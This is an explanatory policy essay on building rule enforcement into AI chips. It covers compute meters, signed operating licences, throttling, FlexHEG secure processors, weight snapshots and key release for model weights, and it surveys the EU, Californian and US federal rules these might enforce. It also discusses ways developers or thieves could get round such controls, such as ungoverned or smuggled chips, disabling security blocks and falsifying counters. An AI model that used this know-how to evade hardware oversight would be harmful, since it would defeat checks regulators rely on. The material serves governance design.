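# Chip-level enforcement of rules on Western frontier AI developers

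## What chip-level enforcement means and which rules exist now

Chip-level enforcement means using functions built into AI chips to make companies obey rules about how they develop AI. Most proposals for such functions are meant either to keep American chips out of rival states, above all China, or to check that countries comply with a future treaty. The functions could also help enforce Western rules on Western companies. Regulators in Washington, Brussels and several American states have rules, or draft rules, for a handful of frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Almost all of these companies use chips that Western firms design. Those chips could count a company's calculations and report the total, or stop working when the company lacks a permit. Chinese firms design chips too, and a Western regulator cannot put its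 functions into those. Should Western chips help enforce these rules even if Chinese chips never do?

Any assessment of chip-level enforcement has to separate the benefit of a rule from the benefit of enforcing it in the chip. A duty to report large training runs does some good by itself, because companies fear fines, auditors read records and employees talk. A counter in the chip is useful only if it adds to that. If a company would have reported truthfully anyway, the counter adds nothing, however useful the report may be.

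### Chips, compute and weights

AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are processors built for training and running large AI models in data centres. Compute is the amount of calculation these chips perform. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

A training run turns data into a model. The developer passes enormous quantities of text or images through a network of numbers, and after each batch the software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the network's predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training or getting the developer's consent, which is why governments worry about the theft of weights.

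Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run averages 40 percent of that peak, a fairly typical share, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 H100s working for a little over three months. The same cluster would perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. Each new generation of chips is faster, so the same run takes fewer chip-days.

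A developer can work out its total from its own records in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. It can also use the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model that applies a trillion weights to each of 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

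The case for governing AI through compute rests on chips being easier to control than the other things that go into a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of chips in one place and draw a great deal of power. Compute can be measured and reported, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government has only a few companies to deal with. The paper also warns that small specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute, and that badly scoped controls threaten privacy and concentrate power.

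### What a chip could do

A chip-level mechanism reports on or restricts a chip's use. It can be part of the chip itself, its firmware (the built-in software that operates the chip) or its enclosure. Much of the literature calls it a "hardware-enabled mechanism". The term covers monitoring, verification and enforcement, some of which intrude on a company's business much more than others.

A regulator might allow a company one training run of up to 10^26 FLOP. With monitoring, the chips keep a running count of their operations, called metering, but the company could still misreport the count. With verification, the regulator can check the count independently, but officials must still go to court or impose a fine if the total is too high. With enforcement, the chips slow down or stop once the company has used up its allowance. One design for enforcement is a chip operating licence, a signed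 digital permission that a chip must hold and renew to run at full speed.

Sastry and colleagues use a coarser division, between visibility into AI development and enforcement of rules about it. They list several enforcement mechanisms, including physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, remote control through hardware, and schemes that require several parties to consent before a risky training run goes ahead. They offer these as illustrations and say they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

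Verification depends on attestation, which is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or workload that an outsider can check. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret number called a private key. One common method is to burn the key permanently into microscopic fuses. The maker also vouches for a matching public key, which reveals nothing about the private key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip combines that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The inspector then checks the signature against the public key. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old response. A valid signature shows that the message came from a chip holding that key and, if the start-up hardware is sound, which firmware the chip was running. It does not show that the firmware measured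 the right thing, and anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip.

Some of the technology for chip-level enforcement already exists. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can attest to their identity, and that a location check can build on this. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. However, a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing, which is what most rules for frontier developers concern.

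### The rules that chips might enforce

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to set thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, long before anyone can test what the model can do. But compute is a crude proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

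The European Union's AI Act sets the lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the provider can contest this before the European Commission. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The technical file must state the compute used in training, but the provider supplies that figure itself.

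California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims.

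Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a 10^26 threshold, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's counterpart is SB 315.

The federal government imposed its own reporting requirement for a little over a year. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. The order required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to describe their training activities, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing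 power of their machines. The order therefore covered hardware as well as models, but only through reporting. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule requiring quarterly reports.

A possible successor, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. They had earlier released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A hardware meter would therefore have to add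 up work done months apart, perhaps on different clusters, and attribute all of it to one model. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

Only the bill's lowest tier is defined by compute alone. The July outline, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), says the next tier covers frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. These developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. Company accounts already record spending and revenue, so a regulator can check those thresholds without data from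 chips.

One provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would lapse after 45 days. The order would bind the company, which would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for wilful breach. Chips with an enforcement function could stop a run that the company had refused to stop, so their value here depends on how often a large American company would defy such an order.

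Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. It would require ongoing assessment of developers of the most powerful models if they had spent at least $5 billion on AI over 36 months, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). On-site assessors would have access to internal models and staff, much like the embedded evaluators (outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access) that some developers have promised to admit. If a company failed to fix a persistent problem, Commerce could order it to act after notice and a hearing. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own obligations in several areas, but the revision would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the end of November, the full text had still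 not been published. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

In September 2026, the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House accord. According to a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promises internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, a team with the authority to implement them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The companies choose their auditors. The commentary supports this flexibility but finds that the government's side of the agreement is left unspecified. The Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking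 a public promise, but the accord does not establish which body decides whether controls are "robust" or what sanctions would follow. A new company that never signed the accord would not be bound by it.

The AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all rely initially on the developer's own count of its compute, as the 2023 order did. SB 315 presumably does too, if it follows its Californian model. The accord's four commitments involve no compute count. No law, draft or pledge found so far requires a training licence, meaning a regulator's permission for a training run above a stated size. Crossing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is legal everywhere these rules apply, but it brings duties. A chip that halted training at the threshold would therefore enforce no existing rule, though one that counted operations could help a regulator find out which developers owe those duties.

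The situation is similar for stolen weights. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to cover cybersecurity for unpublished weights, and would make any theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident. Neither duty would prevent a thief from running the model on whatever chips he had.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American bill that comes closest to putting a legal requirement on the hardware itself, but it is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, not to enforce rules on Western AI developers. Its House sponsors are Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

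As of 4 December 2026 it was close to passage but not yet law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two measures restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Her sources said the bills had changed little and that leaders expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

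The duty applies to chips that leave the United States. Under the March text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary must, within a year of enactment, require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The rule could therefore cover an American developer's cluster in Norway, but it would not cover the same company's cluster in Texas. The mechanism would be meant to detect diversion to a forbidden destination and would not affect how large a model the company trained.

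Whether the bill requires location tracking depends on the version. A draft of August 2025, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The March text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and it counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, takes this to mean that Commerce may choose among roughly four kinds of mechanism, only one of which uses location signals. She also objects that regular audits would give smugglers time to move chips around. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, likewise lists facility inspections, company declarations and location signals as alternatives.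 Supporters have described the bill in stronger terms, as in a statement in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release that credits it with "implementing location verification". Eastland describes the version bound for the defence bill as calling for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which still leaves Commerce a way to comply without any new function in the chip.

No available account describes remote disablement as part of the Chip Security Act. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on the same MIT Technology Review report, states that the Act would reveal where processors are but would not let anyone switch off a diverted one. In the terms used above, the Act goes no further than verification. The expected public cost is also small, at $12 million in spending subject to appropriation from 2026 to 2031, according to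 the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, though Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account. Eastland reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require specialised AI cloud customers outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of processors for government audits. This evidence concerns only locating a chip, and counting a developer's operations or cutting them off is a harder engineering problem.

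American law already requires permission for some uses of chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule effective 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Kasanmascheff, an operator can also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips already on its premises. The rule therefore restricts how chips are used, but officials enforce it through paperwork and investigation, and it applies based on who the customer is, regardless of the size of the training run.

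Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will propose a bill requiring operating licences for advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects. His party will control both chambers by then. It is unclear from Infobae's account whether the plan would cover chips in American data centres. If it didn't, the licences would not apply to most of the machines that American frontier developers use for training.

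## The case for enforcing training licences and compute reports in the chip

Operating licences like the ones Foster wants could in principle cover a cluster in Texas as easily as one in Norway. The researchers who design them mostly have export controls or treaties in mind, but many also want to use them domestically to make frontier developers report their training runs truthfully and stay within a regulator's limits. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) state this view most fully in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper proposes developing a set of tools and letting governments and developers decide whether to use them.

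### What supporters hope to gain

The simplest argument for chip-level enforcement is that it would let regulators check a developer's compute report instead of taking it on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that Europe, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to tell whether a developer's reported total is accurate or leaves out a run.

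O'Gara and colleagues would put a meter on each chip, ideally in a protected part of the hardware. The chip would sign each reading, so the developer would still deliver the report but could no longer change the numbers in it. But it could submit readings from only some of its chips, so O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify which chips were connected during a run. Aarne, Fist and Withers made a similar proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Their example was the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order, which was then still in force.

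A regulator could also get a reliable number by sending in inspectors, but inspectors who read training logs learn how a company designs its models and what data it uses. Supporters think hardware could provide this number while revealing much less. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a secure processor beside each AI chip, a design known as FlexHEG. The processor could reduce a full training record to a statement that a model with a certain fingerprint took a certain number of FLOP, and then to a statement that the total was below the legal limit, which might be all the regulator needs. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks could harm safety as well as profits, because developers who learn of a rival's breakthrough, or fear that rivals will learn of theirs, have more reason to hurry.

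Supporters also want to prevent breaches, because fines and prosecutions come only after a dangerous model exists. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that people can copy the weights from an illegal run without being detected. Petrie and colleagues worry that some violations could do irreversible damage or leave governments unable to punish them. Fines might also be too small to deter developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets them at up to $10 million per violation per day, so defying a stop order for a month would cost up to about $300 million for a single violation. That is small next to the $10 billion of spending that helps define the bill's top tier. Criminal liability would probably worry executives more.

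Hardware might also reassure developers about one another. A company may be willing to spend months testing a model, but not if it suspects a competitor of skipping the tests. Shavit argues that if every company has to make the same investment in safety, none has to worry that others are secretly racing ahead. This assurance covers only developers whose chips have a working enforcement mechanism. Google might learn that OpenAI had kept within its compute allowance, but neither would learn anything about a developer using Chinese chips.

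The remaining argument is that, in an emergency, a legislature can change the law much faster than a chipmaker can change its products. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the tools ready before anyone decides to use them, and CNAS suggests that governments could mandate the features and leave them dormant until a threat appears. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, imagines a frontier developer discovering that a standard way of building AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing biological weapons. If the chips already had an off-switch, a government could shut them down within days, though this would also stop any harmless work they were doing.

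This last argument fits present circumstances better than the others because no government requires a training licence yet. In this view, the hardware is insurance, and its value depends on how likely such an emergency is and whether a direct order to a handful of companies would fail.

### How a chip operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version simple enough to deliver as a firmware update. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID through a web portal or by email. The regulator can also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of computing work. It signs the file with its private key and returns it to the owner, who loads it onto the chip. The chip never has to be online.

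When the chip starts up, it checks that its maker signed the firmware, then looks for a licence. The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own, which prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so an old licence can't be reused. The allowance must be a sensible number. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware, so that nobody else can write a valid licence.

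If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's number, adds the allowance to an internal meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more work until one arrives. The regulator can therefore stop the chip by no longer signing licences, without sending an "off" command that an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

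Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use that up in a little under a week.

A short licence lets the regulator stop a chip quickly but requires more renewals, and a chip may have room in its permanent memory to record only tens or hundreds of them. Petrie suggests making each allowance larger, or having the chip generate a random number for each request so that it needn't keep a record of old licences. He also notes that switching a chip off would forfeit the unused part of its allowance. Owners might try to stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To discourage this, the regulator could sign new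 licences only after receiving attestation that the chip had used its old ones.

Some of this is already commercial practice. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions in processors they already have. But those licences protect Intel's revenue, and a customer who defeats one gains much less than a developer who evades a limit on frontier training.

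### A licensed run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a regulator allows a developer one training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that speed on average. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finishes the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip contributes 10^21 FLOP.

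At 1.75 billion cycles a second, each chip completes about 4.4 × 10^15 clock cycles during the run. Each chip would need five of Petrie's sample licences, the last only partly used, and the cluster would need 500,000. Software could issue and load them automatically.

An allowance in clock cycles only approximately limits the amount of training. If the developer's engineers raised average use from 40 to 50 percent, the same number of cycles would yield 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter more than the regulator meant to allow. A meter that counted arithmetic operations would close this gap. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could measure, including memory traffic, data sent to other chips and energy use. They suggest combining them, partly because a cheat would then have to falsify several readings consistently.

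The example also shows how much the licence period matters in an emergency. If the regulator stopped signing halfway through the run, chips with week-long licences and none stockpiled would halt within a week. With three-month licences, the run would finish before they expired.

A chip without a valid licence could be restricted rather than shut down. O'Gara and colleagues draw on a 2024 design from the research organisation RAND, which divides a licensing system into licences, meters and "throttling actions". Throttling can restrict one function, such as memory transfers, or slow the whole chip. If unlicensed chips run at 1 percent of normal speed, the developer's 100,000 chips do the work of 1,000, and the 29-day run takes about eight years. The slow chips would still be useful for maintenance and small jobs, so refusing a licence by mistake would do less damage than if the chips shut down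 completely.

Even so, a 1 percent limit would not stop every run that lawmakers care about. The same throttled cluster could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days, and a million throttled chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. A regulator would have to base the reduced speed on the largest clusters and lower it as chips improved.

### Three ways to build the meter

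If a meter runs in ordinary firmware, one flaw could unlock every chip that uses that firmware. To address this, Petrie's later design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a minor but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the regulator. The regulator signs a permission that works only for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, which falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip produces faulty results.

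An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, each block needs its own permission, so the regulator would have to provide a billion signatures at every renewal for a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each.

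The security blocks are hard to remove, but they can detect very little of what the chip is doing. FlexHEG, a more ambitious design proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would seal the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with the secure processor, and route everything entering or leaving the chip through that processor. An interlock would stop the chip from carrying out instructions the processor had not approved.

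This arrangement could measure the size of a training run as well as the activity of each chip. During training, chips work on different pieces of data and repeatedly combine their results. Each secure processor would attach a "receipt" to its chip's result, recording how much computation had gone into it. When chips combined their results, the processors would combine the receipts too, so the weights would carry a running total going back to the random numbers training started from. In the example, the processors would block any step that would take the total past 10^26.

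Because the receipt travels with the weights, the count would continue if the developer fine-tuned the model months later on another cluster. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require such a count. But one intermediate result can feed into several later ones, so simple addition would count the same work more than once. Ansari says FlexHEG prevents this double counting, but Petrie and colleagues listed the problem among their open research questions in 2024.

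FlexHEG would also let regulators change the rules without replacing the hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier outline of the design, lists compliance with a regulatory licensing scheme among the rules such a chip could enforce. The secure processor would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them, and it might block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. To stop governments from using updates to impose ever tighter restrictions, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a minimal, permanently approved set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. The same processor could encrypt weights so that only authorised chips could run them.

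All this checking would use some of the chip's capacity. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting the data passing between chips would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power. They multiplied 900 billion bytes a second by 60 operations per byte and compared the result with the chip's peak speed. They took the figure of 60 from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude, so the 3 percent is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

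The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari, citing RAND, reports that the H100 tracks its operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use, and that added logic could cap these counts at a limit set by a licence. But engineers built the counters to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of the three designs against someone determined to cheat.

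He recommends them anyway for domestic rules in the near term, where the companies running the chips are cooperative, and would reserve sealed secure processors for cases that need more assurance. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the argument for enforcement in the chip, because a cooperative company is the one most likely to report its compute truthfully without a counter. The counter would still catch honest mistakes and save an auditor some work, but it would do less against the companies that the other two designs are meant to restrain.

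No chipmaker has deployed any of the three for this purpose, and according to Ansari, on-chip metering still needs research and development. The proposals also come from a small group of people. James Petrie helped write the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, and Onni Aarne worked on both the FlexHEG and CNAS reports, so agreement among the proposals is weaker support than agreement among independent groups would be.

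### Checking a report against saved weights

Shavit proposes a way to check a compute report without a running count of operations. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. A large model is spread across many chips, so each snapshot would contain only a small part of the model. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.

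An inspector would then choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to one of its records. To protect trade secrets, the developer could hand over hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents. The inspector and developer would jointly confirm that retraining from the record would produce the snapshot, and that no other valid record could. The inspector could then work out the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data.

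A developer might train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and report only half of it. Its record would stop halfway through the run, so any snapshot from the second half would match nothing in the record. The inspector would not have to examine every chip. If one chip in ten had worked on the hidden part, and each of those chips held a revealing snapshot, a random sample of 50 chips would miss all of them only about once in 200 attempts.

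Besides compute, a confirmed record shows what kind of data the developer used and how much of the training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Shavit assumes a developer that would break a rule only if it could still appear compliant. This describes a large Western company better than a hostile state, and a good chance of detection may be enough to deter such a company.

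Regulators can already require records and punish companies that falsify them, as Shavit notes. The snapshots would add evidence not written by the company. Inspectors would still need access to the chips and the developer's help with the matching. Shavit presents the scheme as an outline and says that parts of it depend on unsolved problems.

### What the regulator signs and sees

The designs would give a regulator quite different information, and some would tell it very little.

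| Design | What the regulator signs | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | An allowance of clock cycles for one chip | Device IDs, renewal requests and any details it asks the owner for | What work the chip did, and with which other chips |
| Security blocks | A permission for each block's random number | Renewal requests | What work the chip did, and with which other chips |
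| FlexHEG | New rules, and licences for larger runs | Only the facts that the rules call for, such as one model's total compute | The weights, data and code |
| Performance counters | A maximum count, if the chip needs a licence | Counts of operations, data traffic and power use | Which model the operations helped to train |
| Weight snapshots | Nothing | Logs from a sample of chips, and fingerprints of training records | The weights and data themselves |

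With a firmware licence or security blocks, the regulator in the worked example would limit individual chips rather than the training run. Frontier developers also use their chips day and night to serve customers, and the regulator would have to license that work too. A developer could then train a model using an allowance meant for serving customers. A training licence would need something like FlexHEG's receipts or another way to tell which chips had worked together.

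O'Gara and colleagues offer two ways to limit how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could build chips into fixed groups, with fast communication only between chips in the same group. Or each chip could check the identity of the others before exchanging data and accept no more than a set number, which only the regulator could raise. If the regulator set the limit at 10,000 chips, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days instead of 29. Such a limit would slow a large run without forbidding it, and O'Gara and colleagues concede that better methods of training across separate clusters would weaken it.

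### When a developer moves its chips abroad

Petrie accepts that the most straightforward way to govern chips is to control the data centres that house them. His case for an off-switch begins with the economic and strategic pressures that put chips in places where oversight is limited. Oversight is not limited in this way in Texas, but a developer unhappy with American rules could train elsewhere, and supporters can argue that rules built into the chips would still apply there.

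In a narrow technical sense, chip-level controls would still work abroad. If a developer moved 100,000 licensed chips to a country with no rules on training, the chips would still contain the American regulator's public key and would stop working without the regulator's signature. The regulator would not need help from a foreign court or inspector. The new host could not simply install different firmware, because the chips would accept only firmware signed by their maker.

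The law would still bind the company if it moved the chips. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to an American developer as a company, and the EU's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Enforcement through the chip matters more if the company also moves its headquarters, or rents computing power from a foreign operator that won't share its records. Such a company could also look for ungoverned chips, which have no working enforcement mechanism and are therefore unaffected by the American regulator's signature.

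Export licences already give Washington some control over data centres abroad. The Commerce Department can decide who receives the chips and attach conditions to their use, and its November rule covers certain data centres that serve companies headquartered in China. That rule would not cover an American developer training its own models overseas, but a government willing to write it could also write one that does. In that case, chip-level enforcement should be judged by what it adds to an export licence.

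Ansari points out that export controls assume a government can verify how a customer uses a chip after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. CNAS suggests linking a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence, so that an official who found that the customer had broken those terms could refuse the next renewal. With an export licence alone, the chips keep running while the government pursues penalties or blocks later shipments. Linking the licences therefore adds a real benefit, but only if someone discovers the breach.

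Few host governments would welcome a foreign regulator's power to shut down a multibillion-dollar data centre, and Ansari counts concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through compute. Petrie mentions requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which could give the host country a say. If the chips needed both American and host-country signatures, the host could stop them but not keep them running against American wishes. If either signature were enough, the host could keep them running by itself, and the United States could no longer enforce its rule through the chips.

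## The case for tying model weights to authorised chips

Developers have good reason to want chips that protect their model weights, even though they have little reason to want chips with a meter or an off-switch. Weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce fit on a few hard drives. Governments also want to prevent their theft, because a thief can strip out the model's safeguards. Weight protection therefore probably has wider appeal than any other domestic use of chip-level mechanisms.

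Developers often have to run their models on other companies' machines. Nvidia wrote in March 2026 that theft by the owners of those machines is the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Nvidia also sells a remedy, confidential computing, which runs code and holds data in a part of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read.

### One theft, two mechanisms

Discussions of tying weights to chips often confuse two mechanisms that would give very different protection against theft. With key release, the developer encrypts the weights, and a key service gives the decryption key only to authorised chips that pass attestation. With a refusal rule, every governed chip refuses to run a model that lacks a valid signature.

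Suppose an intruder has 16 smuggled H100s and a few dozen Chinese chips, and copies a model with a trillion weights from a developer's cloud storage. At one byte per weight, the file is about a terabyte. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers, could hold the model with room to spare.

If the developer uses key release, the intruder has only a terabyte of encrypted data. His Chinese chips can't produce a signature that the key service accepts. The smuggled H100s can, because they are genuine, but the service won't release the key to them because they aren't on the developer's list of authorised chips. If the service checked only the software, he could get the key by running an exact copy of the developer's program on any genuine chip. Buying more chips doesn't help him, so he has to steal the key, break into an authorised machine or find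 an unencrypted copy.

If the only safeguard is a rule that governed chips refuse to run unauthorised models, a thief who copies the weights can still read the file. Any governed H100s he has will refuse to run the model, provided its signature names the chips allowed to run it. A signature that only vouched for the model would not stop him, because he would have copied it along with the weights. Chinese chips don't check for a signature, so the model will run on them once he has adapted the software. It would also run on any H100 that lacked the check.

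A refusal rule fails if a thief can find a few dozen ungoverned chips anywhere in the world. A rule on training has a much easier standard to meet, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months, which is thousands of chips at any plausible price. A refusal rule could still keep a thief from serving millions of users on Western hardware. Key release, by contrast, needs the mechanism only in the machines the developer chooses to use.

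### How key release works

The fullest public description is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.

After training and fine-tuning, the developer encrypts the model's weights and architecture with a data key, a long secret number. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The developer can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage, because neither can be decrypted without the service.

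To run the model, a server starts a small program called a loader in a protected part of its hardware. The operating system can't read the loader's memory, and the hardware turns off debugging tools that could reveal it. During start-up, a security chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software, including the loader. The loader creates a temporary pair of public and private keys. The hardware signs the fingerprints together with the public key, and the loader sends the signed result, called an attestation, to the key service.

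The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the developer has approved. If both checks pass, it recovers the data key, encrypts it with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back. Someone who intercepts the reply can't decrypt it, because the matching private key exists only inside the loader.

The loader then makes the weights available to the AI chip. A chip with its own confidential mode, such as the H100, can receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them in its private memory. For a chip without one, the server can restrict which programs may communicate with the chip, but the weights are sent to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure.

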